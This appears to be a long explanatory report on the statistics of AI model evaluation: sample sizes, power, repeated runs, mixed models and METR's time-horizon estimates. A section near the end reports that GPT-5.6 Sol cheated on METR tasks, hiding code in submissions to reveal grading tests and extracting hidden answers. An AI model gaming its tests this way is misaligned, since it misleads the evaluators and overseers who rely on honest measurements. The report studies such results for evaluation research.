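Comparing many models further increases the sample needed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models in 666 pairs. With a sample of 100, correcting for that many comparisons raises its minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Getting back to 0.28 would take almost three times the sample. Clusters of related tasks also increase the sample needed, and Miller provides clustered versions of the three variances for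 that case.

### When to buy tasks and when to buy runs

Under Miller's assumptions, three quarters of the variance in a single-run comparison of two models comes from randomness in their answers, so the first few extra runs per task improve precision considerably. Running each model ten times on each of 50 tasks gives the same precision as running it once on each of 154 tasks. For a team that has already run both models once on 50 tasks, the first option takes 450 more runs of each model, and the second takes 104 new tasks and 104 more runs of each model. Extra runs are therefore cheaper if a new task costs more than about 3.3 times as much as running both models once on a task. Tasks that an expert has to write and check will almost always cost more than that.

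Adding runs soon stops helping much. With 50 tasks, going from ten runs to an unlimited number lowers the smallest detectable difference only from 15 points to 13. A team that needs to detect a 5-point difference on tasks in general has to add tasks, even if they are expensive.

Comparing two models justifies more runs per task than scoring one, because both models' results vary randomly from run to run, while pairing removes much of the variance between tasks. If a new task costs 50 times as much as running both models once, the cost rule from the section on repeated runs gives about 12 runs per task here, compared with 10 for a single score.

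Wang's measurements suggest that real comparisons often favour repeated runs even more strongly. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of tasks was typically less than half of that from random variation in the answers. For two training runs of the same model on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. He calculates that averaging 36 answers per task in the SWE-bench comparison would cut the detectable difference to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per task.

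Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an agent needs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At the median spread they measured between runs, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At the smallest spread, 0.7 points, 8 runs are enough to detect a 1-point difference. These run counts apply only to benchmark accuracy, because the calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed and leaves out ω². Nine runs could show that one agent is 2 points better on these software issues, but the table suggests that 500 tasks are too few to show a 2-point lead on software issues in general, unless the agents are very similar.

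### How much power published tests have had

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that low statistical power was common in language-processing research. For each test in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that could be detected with 80% power. On the three smallest test sets, the improvements that papers claimed were well below this minimum.

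| Test set | Examples | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" estimated that only 46% of the comparisons it collected had adequate power. The estimate comes from a regression because most of the papers did not publish the data needed to check power directly. Power was also low in studies using human ratings. The most common design at one 2019 conference, with three raters and 100 items, could usually detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

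Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A survey of 25 people would detect this preference only about 30% of the time. The result is significant in B's favour only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) choose B, so every such result overstates B's lead.

Current agent tests often have far fewer tasks than MRPC. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses five suites of 30 to 100 tasks each. Safety suites can also be too small when the harm is uncommon. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and that the eight suites she examined would detect it between 15% and 59% of the time. Tests can be larger when a computer can generate the cases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that models do not mention in their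 reasoning, uses 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs and finds effects of 1.5 to 6 points. It also reports its minimum detectable effects.

### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

A team rarely knows the variances in advance, but it can estimate them from earlier data or from a pilot, a small trial of the planned test:

1. Run both models several times on a random sample of tasks. If the tasks come in clusters, sample whole clusters.
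2. For each model, calculate the variance between runs of each task and average it over the tasks. This gives σ²(A) and σ²(B).
3. Subtract B's average from A's on each task and calculate the variance of these differences across tasks.
4. From that, subtract σ²(A) ÷ K(A) and σ²(B) ÷ K(B), the luck that the averages still contain. The remainder is ω².

Miller leaves out the fourth step because he assumes many runs per task. With only three runs, leaving it out would double ω² in his example.

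With pass-or-fail tasks and one run each, the team can estimate the minimum detectable effect from the number of tasks and the disagreement rate, which is the share of tasks that only one of the two models passes. The minimum detectable effect is at most about 2.80 × √(disagreement rate ÷ number of tasks). Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, apply this formula to compressed models, which store their numbers with fewer bits to run on cheaper hardware. At a disagreement rate of 10%, the test can detect a difference of 8.9 percentage points with 100 questions and 4.0 with 500. They recommend that evaluators commit to these figures before the run.

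In Zhuang and colleagues' own pilot, the largest change was a 3.2-point drop on 500 questions. That drop is smaller than the detectable effect if the models disagree on 10% of questions, but larger if they disagree on 5%. They could not determine the disagreement rate because they had saved only the averages.

Small pilots give poor estimates of the variance. If the task differences are roughly normal, the true variance could be from half to 3.3 times the estimate from ten tasks, so a plan for 400 tasks might really need 190 or 1,330. Fifty pilot tasks narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.6 times. Pass-or-fail results can be worse. If two models disagree on 10% of tasks, ten pilot tasks have a 35% chance of showing no disagreement, and the formula would then give a required sample of zero tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly advises teams to add a margin for the pilot's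 own uncertainty. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values. They also found that results on a development set can replace a pilot. On one reading test, disagreement between models on the development set predicted disagreement on the final test almost perfectly.

A pilot is even less reliable as a guide to the size of the effect. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one effect was +0.054 (p = 0.021) on 12 items but −0.005 (p = 0.65) on the full set of 25. A second effect was also significant at 12 items but not at 20. The original plan was to run a test on five pairs and require a p-value below 0.05, but the lowest possible p-value for that test with five pairs is 0.0625. The paper reports this as a mistake in its preregistration.

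A team can catch mistakes like that by simulating the whole plan. Card and colleagues suggest generating thousands of artificial data sets with the assumed difference and disagreement rate, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. Simulation is more accurate than the formula on small suites. For the 100-task comparison at the start of this section, the usual normal approximation gives a power of 63%, compared with 54% for the exact test.

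### Stopping when the result looks significant

Suppose the team runs its tasks in batches, checks the p-value after each batch, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Each check is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance, and the team never collects the later data that might have reversed it. If the models are equally good, five evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The measured difference will also tend to be too large, because the team is more likely to stop when random error has inflated it.

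The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tasks in advance and test once. A team that wants the option to stop early can plan its checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Adding tasks after a disappointing result needs the same kind of correction.

Teams that stop an evaluation early to save money need to know whether part of a benchmark would give the same answer as the whole. Huang (2026) tested this in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* by replaying published results in random order. A partial run could show that one agent was better, show that it was not better, or leave the comparison unresolved. Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if the partial run contradicted the full benchmark at most 5% of the time in either direction,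 covered all the main groups of tasks, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons unresolved.

The share of tasks needed was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, because too many comparisons stayed unresolved. These figures are for deciding which agent scores higher by any margin, even a single task. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 points, SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks. The replay treats the full benchmark's result as correct, so it can't show whether the full benchmark had enough tasks.

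### Claims of "no difference" and "no loss"

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have had too little power. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how an AI system's stored memories change between models, handles this well. One change to its method moved the main score by 0.009 on 172 cases, which was not significant. The study calculates that it could have detected only a change of about 0.033 or more, and that detecting 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. It concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none. The 95% interval, from −0.014 to 0.033, shows this more directly because it includes both zero and changes as large as 0.033.

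To claim that two models are equivalent, a team must first declare an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will treat as unimportant. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval is inside the margin on both sides, the team can claim equivalence with at most a 5% chance of being wrong when the true difference is as large as the margin. A claim of "no loss" only requires the interval to stay inside the margin on the side where the new model is worse.

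Before seeing any results, a team has to set its margin, the size below which a difference is too small to matter. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much the wording of a prompt affects automatic judges, uses a margin of 0.02 but acknowledges choosing it after seeing the first judge's results.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculated how many questions such claims need. Singh used 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals to measure how often the two disagree. Similar average scores were a poor guide to how often the models agreed. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

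His formula for the number of questions needed with a margin of 2 points is (1.645 + 0.84)² × disagreement rate ÷ 0.02². If the true difference is zero, this gives 80% power for a claim of "no loss". It gives only 60% power for a claim of "no difference", because the result has to rule out both a loss and a gain of 2 points. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the power for that claim to 80% but requires 39% more questions.

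| Test | Typical disagreement | Questions for "no loss" (Singh's figures) | Questions for "no difference" (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All tests | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GPQA is a harder test than MMLU but needs far fewer questions, because compression changes fewer of its results. All these question counts rise if the compressed model's true score differs slightly from the original's. If the true difference is 1 point, a team would need about 8,700 MMLU questions to show that the compressed model is within 2 points of the original.

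### The August 2026 audit of compressed models

Singh also audited published claims that compression had done little or no harm. He chose three groups of sources and a list of trigger phrases in advance, then took every claim that matched. This gave 17 claims, of which seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from software vendors' documents. He later excluded one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in its source.

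None of the remaining 16 declared a margin in advance, and none released question-by-question results for the tests its claim relied on. Singh could not assess five of them numerically. Four of these left out essential information, such as the number of questions or the original model's score, or gave their main evidence only as a chart. The fifth relied on a score for image captions, which are not simply right or wrong.

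For the other 11 papers, Singh compared the number of questions with the number needed for a 2-point margin. Ten had enough questions across the middle half of the disagreement rates he considered plausible. The eleventh, which introduced the widely used compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 questions. That was enough for disagreement rates below about 11.9%, but a rate of 13% required 2,010, so Singh left the paper undecided.

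Most of the claims Singh could assess rested on reasonably large tests, and the audit did not show any claim to be false. The more serious problem is that readers cannot check the claims. His verdicts depend on disagreement rates borrowed from other models, since no source reported its own. They hold best for claims of "no loss", and any of the ten that claims "no difference" needs rechecking against the higher numbers. Singh worked alone, used two language-model sessions to extract the data and then checked their disagreements himself, and revised his count of undersized tests several times, which he discloses. Sixteen claims are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

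### What a small suite can still support

Many teams could never write 1,000 expert tasks, let alone build 1,000 simulated company networks like AISI's. They can't plan around a target of 969, but they can still use the formula to see which conclusions their existing tasks could support.

A small suite can show that a model is able to do something, because one properly checked success is enough. It can also show whether a model's pass rate is above or below a threshold that is far from its score. A model that passes 45 of 50 tasks has a Wilson interval of 79% to 96%, which is high enough to conclude that it passes more than half of such tasks but too wide to tell whether it passes more than 90%. With ten runs per task, a 50-task suite can detect a 15-point difference between models.

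Repeated runs make a small suite much more useful when it serves as a fixed checklist. If the team only wants to know whether an update changed performance on those 50 tasks, ω² drops out of the formula. Under Miller's assumptions, the team could then detect a change of about 5 points with 20 runs of each version.

For smaller differences on tasks in general, the team should publish the interval and the minimum detectable effect and call the comparison unresolved. It should also agree beforehand what the developer will do in that case. The developer in the opening example could run the extra safety tests unless the results rule out an improvement larger than a stated margin, so that a weak test leads to more caution. With 50 tasks and ten runs each, the margin would have to be about 13 points to give an update that changed nothing an 80% chance of avoiding the extra month.

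## Fitting a statistical model to evaluation results

An average with an interval is enough when every AI model attempts the same tasks and the team only wants to know how often each model passes. It can mislead when the tasks differ between models, for instance if the team dropped hard tasks on which one agent crashed. Averages are also awkward when a suite has several levels of grouping, such as repeated runs of questions within subjects within languages, because a clustered standard error usually handles only one level. Some headline figures are not averages, such as METR's estimate of the length of task an AI agent can complete, which comes from a curve fitted to the agent's results.

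In each of these cases, the team can write an equation for the chance of success and estimate its unknown numbers from the data. Statisticians also call such an equation a model, so below, "statistical model" and "mixed model" mean an equation, and "model" alone means an AI model.

### A mixed model for pass-or-fail results

The standard choice for pass-or-fail results is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). It uses log-odds instead of percentages, that is, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and −2 to 12%. The simplest version is:

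log-odds that a model passes a task = model's ability − task's difficulty

The input is a table with one row per run, listing the model, the task and the result. The software estimates a separate ability for each model. It treats task difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates their spread. "Mixed" means that the analysis combines individually estimated terms with randomly drawn ones. The team can add terms for anything else that might matter, such as the language of the question or the agent's time limit.

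The fit gives each model's ability with a standard error, each task's difficulty, and the spread of the difficulties. The software then calculates generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. If a model has an ability of 1 and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the model passes a task of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is only about 66%. The average is lower because a task 2 units easier raises the chance of success by 22 points, to 95%, while a task 2 units harder lowers it by 46 points, to 27%.

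The same equation helps with the agent that crashed. Other models' results show that the missing tasks are hard, so the fit adjusts the agent's inflated average downward. This works only if, apart from the tasks' difficulty, the crashes were unrelated to how well the agent would have done on them.

A team can check most of the assumptions, but not the last one in this table:

| Assumption | How to check it |
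|---|---|
| Difficulties follow a normal distribution | Plot the estimated difficulties and look for separate clumps or outliers |
| A task is equally hard for every model | Compare predicted and actual pass rates for each model in each subject |
| Runs are independent once ability and difficulty are known | Simulate results from the fit and compare how many tasks always pass or always fail |
| The tasks are random draws from the population of interest | The results cannot show this |

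### NIST's comparison of methods

NIST remarked that evaluators seldom use this family of statistical models. Keller and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared it with two simpler methods, the usual standard error and a calculation from averages that also uses repeated runs.

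All the methods gave similar scores on GPQA-Diamond, but their intervals differed in width. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method gave much wider intervals than the one that uses repeated runs. For generalized accuracy, the simplest method again gave the widest intervals, the repeated-run method gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

The mixed model gets its extra precision partly from its assumptions, so NIST limits its claim to mixed models that are "well specified". If the difficulties on a real benchmark are far from normally distributed, the narrower interval may be wrong, and a team that has not checked the distribution would be safer with the wider one.

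The model's by-products, such as its estimates of question difficulty, may be more useful than the narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the labels are poor. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is also worth checking, because its answer key may be wrong.

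The mixed model also separates variation within questions from variation between them. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic task, their answers to the same table question varied less from run to run, but the table questions differed more from each other. More runs would therefore improve precision more for the logic score, and more questions would improve it more for the table score.

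### Hierarchical Bayesian models at the UK AI Security Institute

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI, 2025) fits similar equations by Bayesian methods. Its statistical models are hierarchical, with questions grouped into subdomains and subdomains into domains, and each level has its own distribution. Each group's estimate combines its own results with those of the other groups. The less data a group has, the closer its estimate moves to the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results.

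In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It scored 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, close to the reasoning score, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two scores. A team could get almost the same figure by averaging the two scores, but it would need another way to calculate the uncertainty.

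The priors in this example are questionable. The prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but the two domains differ by about 1.8 in log-odds. The 8,025 answers are enough to override the prior for each domain's score. With only 20 answers per domain, the same prior would pull the two scores most of the way together, which is a serious problem for a method meant for small samples. The paper recommends a prior predictive check, which would catch this. The team simulates results from the priors alone and judges whether they look plausible. Here the simulated domains would usually score within about 5 points of each other.

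Their rule for equivalence is also unsafe. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval is completely inside the other's. Suppose one model passes 5 of 10 tasks and another passes 500 of 1,000. The first interval runs from about 24% to 76% and contains the second, but the first model's true accuracy could easily be 35% or 65%. The equivalence margin described in the section on planning avoids this mistake.

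Luettgau and colleagues' most useful result for agent evaluations comes from GAIA, the web-browsing and file-handling suite. They ran four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, about ten times per task, totaling 11,650 runs. Most tasks either always passed or always failed. An ordinary fit cannot easily produce so many extreme results because it assumes that runs are independent once the listed terms are known. They therefore used a beta-binomial version, which draws a separate success probability for each combination of model, task and setting from a Beta distribution around the predicted value.

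They compared the two versions with WAIC, a score that estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data and penalises unnecessary complexity. The beta-binomial version scored better. It also scored better than a version without reasoning effort, which suggests that effort matters. In the fitted results, more effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes another use of the beta-binomial, estimating pass@k from fewer runs.

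### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the agent can work unattended.

METR has professionals attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent several times per task and fits this curve to the passes and failures:

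chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task time ÷ horizon)^slope)

The software estimates the two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success is 91% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

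Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The equation gives every task of the same length the same chance of success, which is far from true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Treating all runs as independent would therefore produce an interval that is much too narrow. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap instead:

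1. Draw task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats.
2. Draw tasks at random within each of those families, and runs within each task.
3. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
4. Repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the horizons as the interval.

The procedure resamples the families and tasks as well as the runs, so the interval describes how much the horizon would vary with a new set of tasks. It corresponds to an interval for generalized accuracy and is too wide for judging whether two runs of the same suite agree.

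### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

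The larger suite was still too small for the next models. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Above that length, the curve's shape depends mostly on the equation and on results from shorter tasks, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cost limited the number of tasks. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author explained that the team made roughly the fewest that would give acceptable error bars.

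### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected all its published horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had not been finding the horizon and slope that best fitted the data. It had been maximising:

10 × (fit to the data) − slope²

The second term is a regularization penalty. Machine learning often uses such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to favour slopes near zero. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so its 50% point is to the right of most of the data, and flattening the curve moves that point further right. A weak agent's 50% point is to the left of most of the data and moves further left. METR fixed this by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

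The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. It generally raised 80% horizons. Aigazine had reported METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes, well inside that interval. In its explanation, METR does not say how the mistake was found. An outsider could have found it, since METR publishes its analysis code. Nobody could have detected it from the interval, because METR used the same faulty fit on every bootstrap sample.

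After finding one mistake, METR tested how much its other choices mattered. The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the limit of the suite. The shared-slope figure is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original fit, with the penalty | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected fit | 12.0 hours |
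| Corrected fit, counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

In the third row, better results on easy tasks strangely reduced the horizon by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an agent occasionally fails one, the whole curve has to be flatter to fit that failure, which moves the 50% point to the right. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. The low figure for private tasks comes mainly from leaving out five public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

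To choose between curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the missing results. The curve with a shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, with the shared slope beating METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. These tests favour the lower figure of about 8.4 hours over the published 12. But they cover the whole suite, so they provide little evidence about tasks as long as the horizon itself.

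Good predictions also don't show that the curve describes how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's logistic curve and an exponential curve to results on mathematical programming problems. The AI models' rankings were almost identical under both curves, and the study treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

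METR's fit treats the human completion times as exact, but many are rough. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true value, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its time was overestimated. That would inflate the time horizons of the strongest agents.

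METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating backwards to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 7.6 hours. The method extends a trend beyond the data, and METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Even exact human times would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a separate difficulty for each task, as in the mixed model above, and allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to be nonlinear. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily elsewhere. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have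 grown exponentially.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length matter most for the 80% horizon. An online post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian version of METR's model and found that this horizon depends on which tasks the 80% success rate applies to. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, it was about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was 42 minutes. The post concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

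METR's staff disagreed in the replies. One of the original paper's authors argued that METR's curve already reflects the spread of difficulty, because the fit includes every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built his own Bayesian version, also for randomly chosen tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the post had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, while he had calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty, but kept the low estimate. The statistician's explanation is plausible, but settling the question would require individual human timings, which are not in the public data.

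### Cheating and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

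| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Each rule for scoring runs in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures understates the agent's ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes rewards skill at exploiting the test. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

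The interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours and excludes both of the other estimates. The bootstrap resamples results that METR has already marked as passes or failures, so it cannot reflect doubt about the marking. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

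### The skills that model fitting requires

Fitting a mixed model takes a few lines of code, but the person who writes them has to decide which quantities vary, at which level, and in what shape. The data often don't determine these decisions. The online post on METR's data fitted four growth curves to the same results, all about equally well. A straight line, which means steady exponential growth, puts the first one-month horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating curve puts it in November 2027. An evaluator who publishes only one of these forecasts needs to explain the choice.

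Checking a fitted model is harder than fitting it. Luettgau and colleagues rate the coding for their method as moderately difficult and the quality control as very difficult. Their software explores possible values of the unknowns by random search, so the evaluator has to run several searches and confirm that they reach the same answer. Agreement between the searches shows that the calculation worked, but the equation could still be wrong.

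A stronger test uses fresh data. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) fitted a mixed model to the verdicts of language models that grade outputs in batches. To test it, the researchers kept the fitted model unchanged, collected 100 new batches in shuffled order, and used the model to simulate 500 sets of verdicts for the same orders. The real verdicts depended on earlier ones about as much as the simulated verdicts did.

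An evaluator also has to know what the interval leaves out, and that requires understanding how the team collected and marked the data. METR's March post sets a good standard by listing the main sources of uncertainty and estimating the size of most of them. The published interval accounts for the choice of tasks, which often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, but not for errors in the human times or the choice of curve.

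## How often published evaluations leave the statistics out

To judge a published score, a reader needs to know at least how many tasks the suite had, how many times the model attempted each one, and how wide the confidence interval is. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for AI tools in software engineering, also requires the confidence level, the sampling procedure and any rule for stopping early. Without these, a reader can't tell how the evaluator obtained the interval. An evaluator who claims that one model beats another also needs to report the paired difference.

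Since October 2025, several researchers have counted how often published evaluations leave out statistics. Some read papers that introduce benchmarks, and others read what developers publish about safety tests of their own models.

### Research papers that introduce benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and a language model. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts rejected another 77. One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each remaining paper, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into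 categories for counting.

The category covers any uncertainty estimate or test, and the published rule doesn't require the method to be appropriate. A paper that used the usual confidence interval on only 15 tasks would apparently count. The share of papers with sound statistics is therefore probably below 16%.

The coding was also fairly noisy. Two experts independently reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 across all questions, on a scale where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means they gave the same answer on about 76% of papers. If the question about uncertainty was typical, and experts were equally likely to err in either direction, each would have been wrong about 14% of the time. Errors at that rate could by themselves produce most of a 16% figure.

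The question was probably easier than most, since an expert only had to look for an interval or a p-value, whereas other questions required judging whether a definition is contested. Bean also read the annotations for all 445 papers. The figure is still best read as "a small minority" rather than a precise percentage.

It would also be a mistake to quote the 16% as the share of evaluation teams that use statistics, because the researchers who publish a new benchmark are often not the people who test a model before its release. Few if any of these papers could have followed Miller's advice on error bars, which appeared in 2024, the last year of the review.

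Agent benchmark papers also often leave out details of how they ran their evaluations. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclose these details. The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for classical benchmarks. None of the twelve disclosed its costs, and none fully specified its harness, the software that runs the agent, mainly because the papers identified the agent's computing environment by a label that its maintainers can later attach to different contents.

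Because of that omission, a reader who repeats the test and gets a score 3 points lower can't use a confidence interval to tell whether chance or a changed environment caused the difference. The study is a pilot with only five scoring fields, and it calls for a larger audit with several raters.

### Developers' reports on safety tests

The most detailed standard for developers' reports is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria concern how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Most require non-statistical information, such as a description of the threat or of how the developer recruited human experts for comparison. One requires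 the number of test items, and another requires measures of uncertainty and the number of runs.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three model reports from April to June 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated the report on every criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, with a written reason. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting where necessary. They sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing.

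All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. The table compares what each report disclosed.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criteria at least partly met for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |

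Google DeepMind's report met the fewest criteria overall, but it was the only one with labelled intervals for this test, so readers could see how precise the score was. It gave no human score for comparison. The other two reports included a human score, but without labelled intervals, readers could not tell how precise the test score was.

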